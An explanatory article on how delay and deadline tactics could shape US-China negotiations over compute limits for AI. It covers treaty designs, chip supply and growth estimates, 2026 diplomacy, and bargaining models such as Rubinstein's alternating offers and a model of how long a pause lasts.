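# Delay and Deadline Tactics in Negotiations over Compute Limits for AI Development

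## Compute limits and the state of the talks in late 2026

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computing power a state or company may use to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have proposed such limits to slow or halt work on AI systems they consider dangerous. The leading powers, above all the United States and China, would have to negotiate any limit that bound them, and both countries would presumably keep buying chips and building data centres during the talks. A year of talks could therefore change how much computing power each side has and what it can demand. One government might gain by dragging the talks out while the other ran short of time, money or political support. Economists have studied this kind of delay for decades, and there is a long record of it in arms control and trade negotiations.

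### Why compute is easier to limit than algorithms or skill

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train an AI system and to run it afterwards. Training builds the system by adjusting billions of internal numbers using large amounts of data. Specialised chips in data centres supply the compute. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. These totals are usually written as powers of ten, where 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros and 10^25 is ten times as much.

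AI also improves through better algorithms and more skilled researchers, but a treaty can hardly restrict either. An algorithm can be copied as a file or carried in the memory of an engineer who changes employer. Chips are easier to limit because they are expensive physical objects, a leading AI developer needs thousands of them, and very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, describes the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore, in principle, count every new AI chip in the world.

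Chips that manufacturers have already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, has estimated that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it searched only large sites and identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. A government that signed a limit today could not be sure that its rival had declared all its chips.

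### Three forms of limit

A *ceiling per training run* caps the total FLOP that a developer may use to train one model. The cap is the same for every developer and doesn't limit how many chips they may have. Inspectors therefore have to determine how the chips are being used, since a data centre that serves existing models to customers could also train one that exceeds the cap.

A *ceiling on chips held* limits the number of chips a state may have, or their total computing speed. Counting chips is simpler than monitoring how they are used, but the two sides first have to agree on how large each share should be. In an invented example, the leading state has 10 million chips and the state behind it has 2 million. An equal ceiling of 5 million would force the first to give up half its chips and let the second more than double its stock.

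A *freeze at existing levels* avoids that quarrel, because each side keeps what it has and adds nothing. In the same example, it would preserve the five-to-one ratio indefinitely. It also makes the date of the count important, because a state may keep every chip it installs before then.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty, which combines the first form with strict control over where chips may be located. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring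 for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

Those numbers are low by present standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so under the draft nobody could train another model with that much compute, though people could keep using existing systems. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They would also restrict research into algorithms, since better methods get more capability from the same FLOP and so make a fixed limit less effective.

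The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At half that speed, 16 unmonitored chips would take roughly two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and roughly four years to reach the prohibited range, which starts at 10^24.

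Other proposals would allow far more compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, whose strict thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would use four times the lowest limit but only 0.4 per cent of the highest. The proposals differ much less on method. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, though only two include caps on chip production.

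A lower ceiling is also harder to enforce. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. A negotiator who argues for a low ceiling on safety grounds is therefore also asking for the most intrusive inspections.

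### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As far as the public record shows, neither government has proposed a compute limit in any of the three forms. Their agreements on AI in 2026 consist mainly of a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and an unwritten understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

China and the United States held a single official dialogue on AI in May 2024, and talks then froze for two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). They resumed after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He spoke of promoting the technology's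 development and improving its governance, but did not mention limits.

President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September produced plans for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Both governments also said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They have yet to settle what would go through it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and the two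 would then have to agree how serious an event must be before one warns the other.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and he confirmed the alert channel, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, targeting Chinese firms that rent American chips in data centres outside China. The rule limits compute, but Washington imposed it unilaterally and only on the Chinese side.

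Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. According to the Chinese account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account also includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The Chinese account does not mention chips, and the White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

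The rest of the outcome is known only from spoken remarks. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains this. Trump said on the day of the meeting that both leaders thought safety measures "at least on a minimal basis" were a good thing. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a report by the Czech site iDNES.cz. A day later he spoke of "joint guardrails". In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) compared the phrase with the Chinese foreign ministry's short record and found little detail there to explain it. Press reports do not make clear whether the new dialogue held its own formal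 session in November.

Any statement about how the two governments would bargain over a compute limit is for now a prediction. The specialists VOA interviewed before Shenzhen did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

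### Why neither government accepts a slowdown

The United States cites its lead in AI as the reason not to slow down. "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," Trump told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News. He added that people wanted to stop American progress because the country was ahead, by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He has since declared that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Estimates of the lead differ. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

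Beijing objects to who is asking for slower AI development and on what terms. In September the heads of three American AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for a more measured pace. Asked about these calls on 14 September, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". State newspapers were blunter. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that called the executives' appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

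Guo's answer did not rule out a slowdown. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the ministry had responded to the framing and had taken no position on any particular mechanism for slowing down. He also pointed out that Amodei's essay pairs a slower pace with a ban on chip sales to China, so Beijing would naturally weigh the competitive effect along with the safety benefit. Chinese leaders do not dismiss the danger. In a 2026 speech, Xi called for constant refinement of "measures to forestall loss of control" and for a "consensus-based global governance framework". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes both phrases.

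A more technical objection comes from Liu Chong, who directs research on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. He argued after the September summit that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw one clear line between safe and dangerous. His proposal, reported by the Korean correspondent 최 in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, would replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. It would begin with a shared vocabulary for what counts as dangerous autonomy, which model behaviours are security incidents, and when developers should slow or stop training. This is an argument against a permanent compute threshold, but not against an adjustable one. Scher and colleagues would also let the parties change their thresholds after the agreement took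 effect, so the two positions are closer than they look. But a shared vocabulary takes time to work out, and both countries would be adding compute in the meantime.

### The basic terms of bargaining

A dispute over a shop lease has most of the important features of such a situation. A baker's lease has run out, and she and her landlord are negotiating a new one. Until they sign, she stays in the shop at the old rent of 2,000 a month. The landlord wants 2,600, the current rent for similar shops.

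If the talks collapse, the baker has to move her ovens and loses customers, and the landlord has an empty shop. Each person's *disagreement payoff* is what they would be left with in that case, and whoever has the better one can refuse more. While the talks go on, each month at the old rent saves the baker 600 and costs the landlord 600. This monthly gain or loss is the *interim payoff*. The landlord was counting on the higher rent to repay a loan, so he covers the gap from savings of 3,000. These savings are his *reserves*, and they last five months.

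Now the baker asks for another survey of the roof, and the landlord hears the same request whatever her reason. She may be *stalling*, which means prolonging talks because the delay itself brings a gain, in her case 600 for each month. Or this may be *honest delay*, where the roof really does leak and they can't agree a fair rent until a builder has looked at it.

In talks over a compute limit, the *leader* would be the state ahead in AI capability and the *follower* the state behind it. Either could be in the baker's position. The disagreement payoff would be the continued race. Both governments now seem to rate it fairly high, which partly explains why neither has asked for a limit. Trump expects to stay ahead, and McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The interim payoff would include whatever compute and technology each side added during the talks, minus the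 cost. American export rules already affect this payoff by making each month of building more expensive for China.

Reserves would include money, a stock of chips, the lead itself, and political support at home. Political support can fall quickly. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on promises as a result.

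A close counterpart to the survey of the roof would be a request for six more months of technical work on how to find undeclared chips. The request would be reasonable, because so many chips can't be traced to an owner. But a government that was filling new data centres during those six months would also have strong reason to make it.

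## Working out which side gains from delay

A negotiator who suspects the other side of stalling can check whether delay would pay. The comparison is between signing now and signing a month from now. A party gains from another month of talks when

*interim payoff + (discount factor × value of next month's expected deal) > value of today's deal*

The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values a gain one period later, relative to the same gain now. A party with a monthly factor of 0.99 values a deal worth 100 points next month at 99 points today. More patient parties have higher factors. An expected value is the average over everything that might happen by next month, including a collapse of the talks, weighted by probability.

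Suppose a state values today's deal at 100 points, expects next month's terms to be worth 100.5, and gains 1 point from the chips it installs in the meantime. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth 1 + 99.5 = 100.5, so the state should keep talking. Without the new chips, waiting would be worth 99.5 and it should sign. Now suppose it gets the chips but sees a 2 per cent chance that the talks collapse during the month, leaving it with a disagreement payoff of 60. Waiting is then worth 99.7, so it should again sign. In each case the margin is half a point or less, and the rival can only guess at the values behind it.

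Comparing a deal now with a deal one month later can miss gains that take longer to arrive. A state whose new chip factory opens in six months may lose a little with each month it waits but still gain overall once the factory opens, so an analyst should repeat the comparison for delays of six months, a year and two years. Both parties may gain from waiting, in which case the talks drag on and neither objects. If only one gains, the other has a reason to offer it better terms for signing early, and how much better depends on their relative bargaining strength.

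### A freeze with two growth rates

In this invented example, the leader holds 75 units of compute, the follower holds 15, and the treaty would freeze each side's holdings on the day it is signed. The table shows each side's holdings at three possible signing dates, first with the follower's compute growing faster and then with the growth rates swapped.

| Signature | Leader doubles yearly, follower triples | Follower's ratio | Leader triples yearly, follower doubles | Follower's ratio |
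|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 75 and 15 | 0.20 | 75 and 15 | 0.20 |
| After one year | 150 and 45 | 0.30 | 225 and 30 | 0.13 |
| After two years | 300 and 135 | 0.45 | 675 and 60 | 0.09 |

Delay favours whichever state's compute is growing faster. If the follower's compute triples each year while the leader's doubles, and the follower values the treaty in proportion to the ratio of its compute to the leader's, the treaty becomes about 3.4 per cent more valuable to it each month. A monthly discount factor of 0.99 lowers that value by only 1 per cent, so the follower gains from waiting even if the new chips bring it nothing in the meantime. If the growth rates are swapped, the leader's advantage rises from 5 to 1 to more than 11 to 1 in two years, and the leader has a reason to stall.

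A government might care about the leader's margin as well as the ratio. When the follower triples, its ratio more than doubles in two years, but the leader's margin grows from 60 units to 165. A follower worried about the largest model that only its rival could train might therefore decide that it was losing by waiting. An analyst has to work out which measure the government uses before predicting what it will do.

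Of the three forms of limit, only a freeze gives a state a higher permanent limit for each month it keeps building before signature. This incentive to delay weakens if the treaty counts holdings at an earlier baseline date. Under an equal ceiling on chips held, a state that built more before signature would only have more to give up. Under a ceiling on each training run, it could still use the extra chips to serve customers or keep them in case the treaty failed.

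### What a year of talks would change

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. These starting shares, rather than 75 and 15, give a Chinese-to-US ratio of roughly 0.14. China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling.

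The count by owner leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and both amounts could be large. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch counted only hardware that physically entered China, so chips rented abroad would add to the total. Two governments that wanted to freeze the present ratio of their compute would first have to agree on what it was.

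Growth in computing power makes the date on which holdings are counted more important. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That figure measures new sales, not the total stock, but if sales grew steadily at that rate, the chips sold in any one year would supply about 60 per cent of all the computing power sold up to the end of that year. After a year of talks, most of each side's computing power could therefore come from chips bought since the talks began.

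Growth in 2023 was much faster, about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The largest installations have grown at a similar pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. Epoch AI has since calculated a doubling time of seven months for the largest single data centre, counting from August 2024.

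A state can also build a data centre within a single round of negotiations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest builder of a frontier data centre so far needed around four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site allows 12 months. If a state asked for six months of technical study, as in the earlier example of undeclared chips, it could start and finish a data centre before the experts reported.

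The capability gap is harder to judge. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Finke thinks each state's aims for a treaty may depend sensitively on the size of this gap when it signs. A new dispute about the gap arose in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, in Moonshot's own published results, K3 beat the American model Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. A government could cite either comparison to support its view of the size of the gap.

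A seven-month gap looks small next to the difference in compute. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, attributes this to how each country divides its chips. American compute is spread across many companies and uses, and even Google, which probably had the most, held only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute. A follower that put more of its chips into one project could catch up, or even lead, with a smaller national stock. A treaty that froze national totals would still allow this, so the follower might accept a poor ratio sooner than the national totals alone would lead one to expect.

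### Why a fixed limit loses force

Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit at an uncertain rate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, after one year, a run at the MIRI draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would do what had previously taken between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

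After about 15 months at the slow rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, without exceeding the ceiling. At the fast rate, this would take about four months.

To keep the ceiling's original effect, negotiators would have to lower it after a year to between 3.3 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would struggle to enforce the lower figure. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored would need roughly four years to perform 10^24 operations, but they could train an equally capable model in about 16 months after a year of threefold progress, or in 24 days after a year of sixtyfold progress.

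The draft's restrictions on research into algorithms would apply only once states had joined, so the research would continue during the talks. A compute limit that both sides accepted in January might be far too high by December, and with a range of 3 to 60 they could reasonably disagree about how far. Delay therefore helps whichever government least wants an effective limit, since it may not have to reject the treaty if it can keep the original number in the text long enough.

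### Money, elections and the risk of catastrophe

The leader's growth depends on money as well as chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or slow down. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have also added compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. Once they hold most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as total production, and spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

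If financial problems do slow the leader, a state that gains from delay this year may lose from it in 2028. But Chinese developers also have financial problems. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn only about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. State support could cover part of the gap, but the money would come from Beijing's reserves.

Elections can change a negotiation suddenly, whereas chip stockpiles grow a little each month. President Trump's term ends in January 2029. As that date approaches, Beijing might discount an American promise because the next president could withdraw it, or it might hurry to sign with a president whose views it knows. An analyst can't tell which from the date alone, but can still take the date into account, since a deal expected in February 2029 would be with a different American government.

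Both sides bear the risk of catastrophe, whoever builds the dangerous system. In the monthly test this risk works like impatience, because a state that expects a 1 per cent chance of disaster during the month must value next month's deal 1 per cent less. In the illustrative case, the tripling follower gained 3.4 per cent a month from its improving ratio and lost 1 per cent to discounting. If signing would remove the risk, the follower would still gain from delay unless it thought that another month without a treaty carried a risk of more than about 2.3 per cent, or roughly 25 per cent over a year. A government can therefore take the danger quite seriously and still gain by waiting.

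### How compute growth shortens a treaty's life

Compute growth can also make a signed treaty harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a leader and a follower that have already agreed to pause, but does not model the talks before the pause. Its central quantity is the *response window*, the time a state has to act after its rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the rival's gain becomes decisive.

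The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap narrows, and has to close the last part through its own slower research, so catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lag.

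During the pause, both states go on installing chips but stop improving their AI. The visible gap between them therefore stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed, so the follower's research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats at month 12 starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but its own research runs twice as fast, and it catches up in 8.61 months. If it waits until month 24, its research runs four times as fast and it catches up in 5.74 months. The catch-up time falls by less than half each year because, in the model, extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

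Inspections have to deter cheating within that window. Gan gives each state 2.5 points if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that breaks out gets 3.2 points if its rival does not respond, but only 1.0 if it is caught in time and the rival restarts. On those numbers, a 32 per cent chance of being caught within the window makes cheating worth no more than complying. If the window is 12 months, inspectors can reach 32 per cent with a low detection rate, averaging one finding every 31 months. A shorter window requires a higher rate.

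Each state gains 1.5 points by pausing instead of racing, so neither will give up more than that for inspections. Under Gan's assumption about how many points inspections use, 1.5 points is enough for at most 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, the chance of detection reaches 32 per cent after 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If the follower can catch up faster than that, the inspections needed to deter it would use more points than the pause gains.

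| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Each state's payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, both states would get less from the pause than the 1.0 they expect from racing, so both would stop cooperating even if neither had cheated.

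The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Halving the cost of inspections would extend it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would prevent the pause from starting. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose the payoffs and the inspection cost himself. He says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. The 18.9-month result illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate how long a real treaty would last.

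Two of the model's simplifications matter to its users. A 32 per cent chance of detection means that a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time, and a government worried about catastrophe would probably want much better odds. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, but with the same inputs, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while its rival cheated from the first day would fall behind for a time and still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

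Capability would keep advancing while the two sides talked, so the 12, 8.61 and 5.74 months can't be read as a timetable for negotiations. Gan's comparison of different followers is more useful. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, which is below the critical window. If a follower used the talks to close the compute gap, it might win a better share in a treaty that neither side could afford to verify. But halving the assumed cost of inspections would lower the critical window to 3.45 months and make a pause between those two states possible again. Some delay could therefore make a deal more valuable to both sides if they used it to learn how to inspect more cheaply.

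### The case that the follower gains

Forecasts of Chinese growth give the follower some reason to wait. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of world AI compute at around 11 per cent, measured by electrical power, and assumes it will reach around 15 per cent by 2031. The share would then grow by about 6.4 per cent a year over five years. If China valued a freeze in proportion to its share, it would gain from delay with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 but not with one of 0.90. On these numbers, China would gain from stalling only if it were patient or got a good deal of use out of its chips in the meantime.

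Supply could improve faster than that. The main obstacle for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Epoch AI also says the specifications of Chinese hardware are catching up, although manufacturing limits and unreliable software still hold it back. China has plenty of electricity for any chips it can get, and TIME says this advantage could become critical if China's stock of chips grows.

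American policy could also help the follower. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 chip to China, and the Council on Foreign Relations has warned that looser controls on that chip could significantly erode the American advantage. The case that delay helps the follower therefore depends on Chinese memory makers meeting their targets or Washington relaxing its controls, and on the talks lasting long enough for either to matter. Based on the memory forecast, that means at least until 2028.

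### The case that the leader gains

More memory doesn't help Huawei much if Nvidia gets more computing out of each gigabyte. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow from nearly 3 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028. With eleven times the memory and nine times the compute per gigabyte, Nvidia would have roughly a hundredfold lead. Epoch therefore thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese memory.

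Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are weaker, they add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent. Huawei's output this year is also boosted by foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. Many of its chips contain this memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Smuggling on a much larger scale wouldn't close the gap. With ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, Huawei would still reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

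The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result. Even under very generous assumptions about Huawei's production, it projected that Huawei's output would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls may hurt China more as training clusters grow, because the extra chips it needs become harder to manage. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, for example, might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

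China's stock of AI compute is about 14 per cent as large as America's, while Huawei's new output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Unless imports, smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers make up the difference, China's stock should shrink relative to America's with each month of building. China would then do better with a freeze today than with one in 2028, and America would have the stronger reason to prolong the talks.

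For the next two years, the case that delay helps the leader has better support than the case that it helps the follower, because it is based on current production and most of the follower's gains come later. But it depends on export controls staying in place. Washington can change them at any time, and China would probably ask it to in any talks on compute. The AI Futures Project found that the compute gap is on course to stay the same size, based on reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If that is right, waiting does not improve the ratio much for either government, and the other drawbacks of delay matter more.

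### The case that both lose

Barnett, who works at MIRI, is more interested in whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to than in who gets the better ratio. He lists developments that would make restraint harder or impossible, and most of them would continue during talks. Chips would spread to more owners and countries. Researchers would keep improving algorithms and learning to train one model across many small sites. Developers might train a catastrophically dangerous system.

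Some of this could be undone. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, and inspectors might still be able to find chips in hidden facilities, though with difficulty. Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it, and the largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte. No one knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. According to Epoch AI, the best openly downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so a dangerous capability might not stay with its first developer for long.

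The prospect of a treaty could itself speed up the spread of chips. Barnett expects that states anticipating a ban might stockpile compute to hide some of it from inspectors. Each side would then have a larger hidden stock to worry about and would need more intrusive inspections before it could sign.

Barnett's argument assumes that restraint is worth having and that both governments might come to want it. A government that thinks the danger is low, or expects to win the race safely, loses little if the chance of a limit disappears. The argument also gives less weight to what delay might achieve. Barnett wants governments to develop chip monitoring that could withstand an attack by a hostile state, and he says today's methods need to advance beyond prototypes. That work would take time, so a government could honestly cite it as a reason to wait.

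Barnett finds no clear point of no return for any of these developments. He suspects that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so he recommends acting early. In the monthly test, losing the ability to impose a limit counts the same as a catastrophe or a collapse of the talks, because it leaves no useful deal to sign next month. A 3 per cent chance of that each month would cancel the tripling follower's gain from waiting, but nobody yet knows whether the real chance is higher or lower.

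## How patience, reserves and the last offer set the terms

The monthly test takes the value of next month's deal as given. Predicting that value requires a theory of how two parties divide a gain when either can refuse an offer and make another. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) provides the standard theory, a simple game in which each party's share of the gain can be calculated exactly.

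### Taking turns to make offers

Two parties have to divide a surplus, the total amount by which a deal would leave them better off than no deal. One proposes a division. The other can accept, which ends the game, or refuse and make its own proposal a round later. They can keep taking turns indefinitely. Each round of delay lowers the value of a party's share at the rate set by its discount factor. Both parties know both discount factors, and neither can go back on a deal.

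A proposer has no reason to offer more than the responder could get by refusing, and an offer of any less would fail. Let d1 be the first proposer's discount factor and d2 the responder's. Let x be the share that the first proposer keeps whenever it makes the offer, and y the share that the responder keeps when its own turn comes. By refusing, the responder would get y one round later, which is worth d2 × y to it now. The first proposer has to offer that much and keeps the rest:

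*x = 1 − d2 × y*

The responder reasons in the same way when it makes an offer:

*y = 1 − d1 × x*

Substituting for y gives x = 1 − d2 + d1 × d2 × x, and therefore

*x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)*

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that the game has only one equilibrium outcome. With any other division, at least one party could do better by changing its plan at some stage.

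Suppose one side has a discount factor of 0.95 per round and the other 0.80. If rounds are five months apart, 0.95 per round is roughly equivalent to the monthly 0.99 used earlier. When the patient side proposes first, it gets 0.20 / 0.24, or 83 per cent. When the impatient side proposes first, it gets 0.05 / 0.24, or 21 per cent, which leaves 79 per cent for the patient side. Going first therefore adds only four percentage points to a side's share here. If rounds were a tenth as long, the patient side would get about 81 per cent whichever side went first.

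When both sides are patient, a small difference in patience can greatly change how they split the surplus. With monthly discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the more patient side gets about two thirds. In negotiations over a compute limit, the risk of catastrophe works like impatience. If one government sees a 1 per cent monthly risk until a treaty is signed, and an otherwise equally patient rival sees none, the model predicts that the first will get only about a third of the surplus. A government that wants a treaty because it fears AI may therefore have a reason to hide how afraid it is.

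### When each round costs a fixed amount

Rubinstein also analysed talks in which each round costs a party a fixed sum instead of a percentage of its share. Suppose there is 100 to divide, and a round costs one side 2 and the other 3. The side with the lower cost gets all 100 if it proposes first and 98 if it doesn't.

When its rival demands everything, the high-cost side does better to agree and get nothing. If it refused, it would lose 3 by waiting for its own turn to make an offer. It could then keep only 2, because that is all its rival would lose by refusing in return, so refusing would leave it 1 worse off. The result would be almost the same if the costs were 2.9 and 3. If the costs are exactly equal, however, the model no longer predicts a single outcome, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that some equilibria then involve delay.

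A forecast that swings from nearly everything to nearly nothing on a difference of 0.1 is too fragile to apply to real governments, but it gives analysts a reason to ask what kind of cost each side bears. If a treaty loses force as algorithms improve, both sides lose a percentage of its value. A minister who loses the same amount of support at home each month, whatever the terms, bears a fixed cost. The prediction also depends on each side seeing that the other is still bearing its costs. *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018) shows that when the two sides bear these costs in secret and the costs are small, bargaining can turn into a contest in which each side waits for the other to drop out.

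### Experiments on patience

Whether patience brings better terms is hard to test, because patient people may differ from impatient ones in other ways. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, addressed this by randomly assigning how long each refusal would delay a person's payment. They had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, divide $50 in pairs by alternating offers. All the bargaining took place in one session, but in the main treatment each refusal delayed one person's eventual payment by a week and the other's by a month. Both knew this, and after each refusal there was a 25 per cent chance that the game would end with nothing for either. Each student played ten games and received the payout from one of them.

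The students with weekly delays asked for an average of 54.1 per cent in their opening offers, compared with 52.1 per cent for those with monthly delays. The difference was statistically clear and grew with experience; over the last five games, the averages were 54.7 and 51.5 per cent. About half of all opening offers were equal splits.

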